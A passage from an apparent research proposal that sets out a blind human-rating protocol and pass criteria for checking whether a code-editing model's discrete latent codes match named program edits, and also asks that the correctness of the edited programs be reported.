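3. **Choose the inputs.** Before generating any test outputs, other programmers mark which test programs each named edit could apply to. Each code gets 30 of these programs, all from different problems.
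4. **Swap the codes.** For each program, generate one output with the code under test and one with a different code chosen at random. This gives 64 × 30 × 2 = 3,840 outputs.
5. **Rate them blind.** Three new programmers judge each output without knowing its code. They choose from eight names, including that of the code under test, or answer "none of these".
6. **Apply the pass mark.** A code passes if most raters choose its name for at least 24 of its 30 outputs, and for no more than 6 of the 30 outputs from other codes.

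The first part of the pass mark would exclude weak codes. A code that makes the named edit half the time would score at least 24 out of 30 in fewer than 1 in 1,000 tests, while one that makes it 90% of the time would do so in about 97% of tests. The second part would exclude names so vague that they fit almost any edit. At one minute per judgement, the rating would take 192 hours, or eight hours for each of 24 programmers.

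A reasonable standard for the whole model would be at least 32 passing codes, with at least 20 different names between them. Without the second requirement, a model could pass with 32 codes that all add heaps. The clustered continuous model should go through the same test, to show whether the codebook made a difference. For the other four seeds, checking whether each passing code has a close match would be enough. A close match could be defined, for example, as a pair in which each code shares at least 70% of its edits with the other.

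Researchers should also run every output program and report separately how many are still correct. A program with a new heap and a bug is evidence that the latent code means "use a heap", but it doesn't help a programmer much. The required success rate depends on the application. A rate of 80% may be enough for hints that a programmer will check, but players would soon give up on a jump button that failed one time in five.
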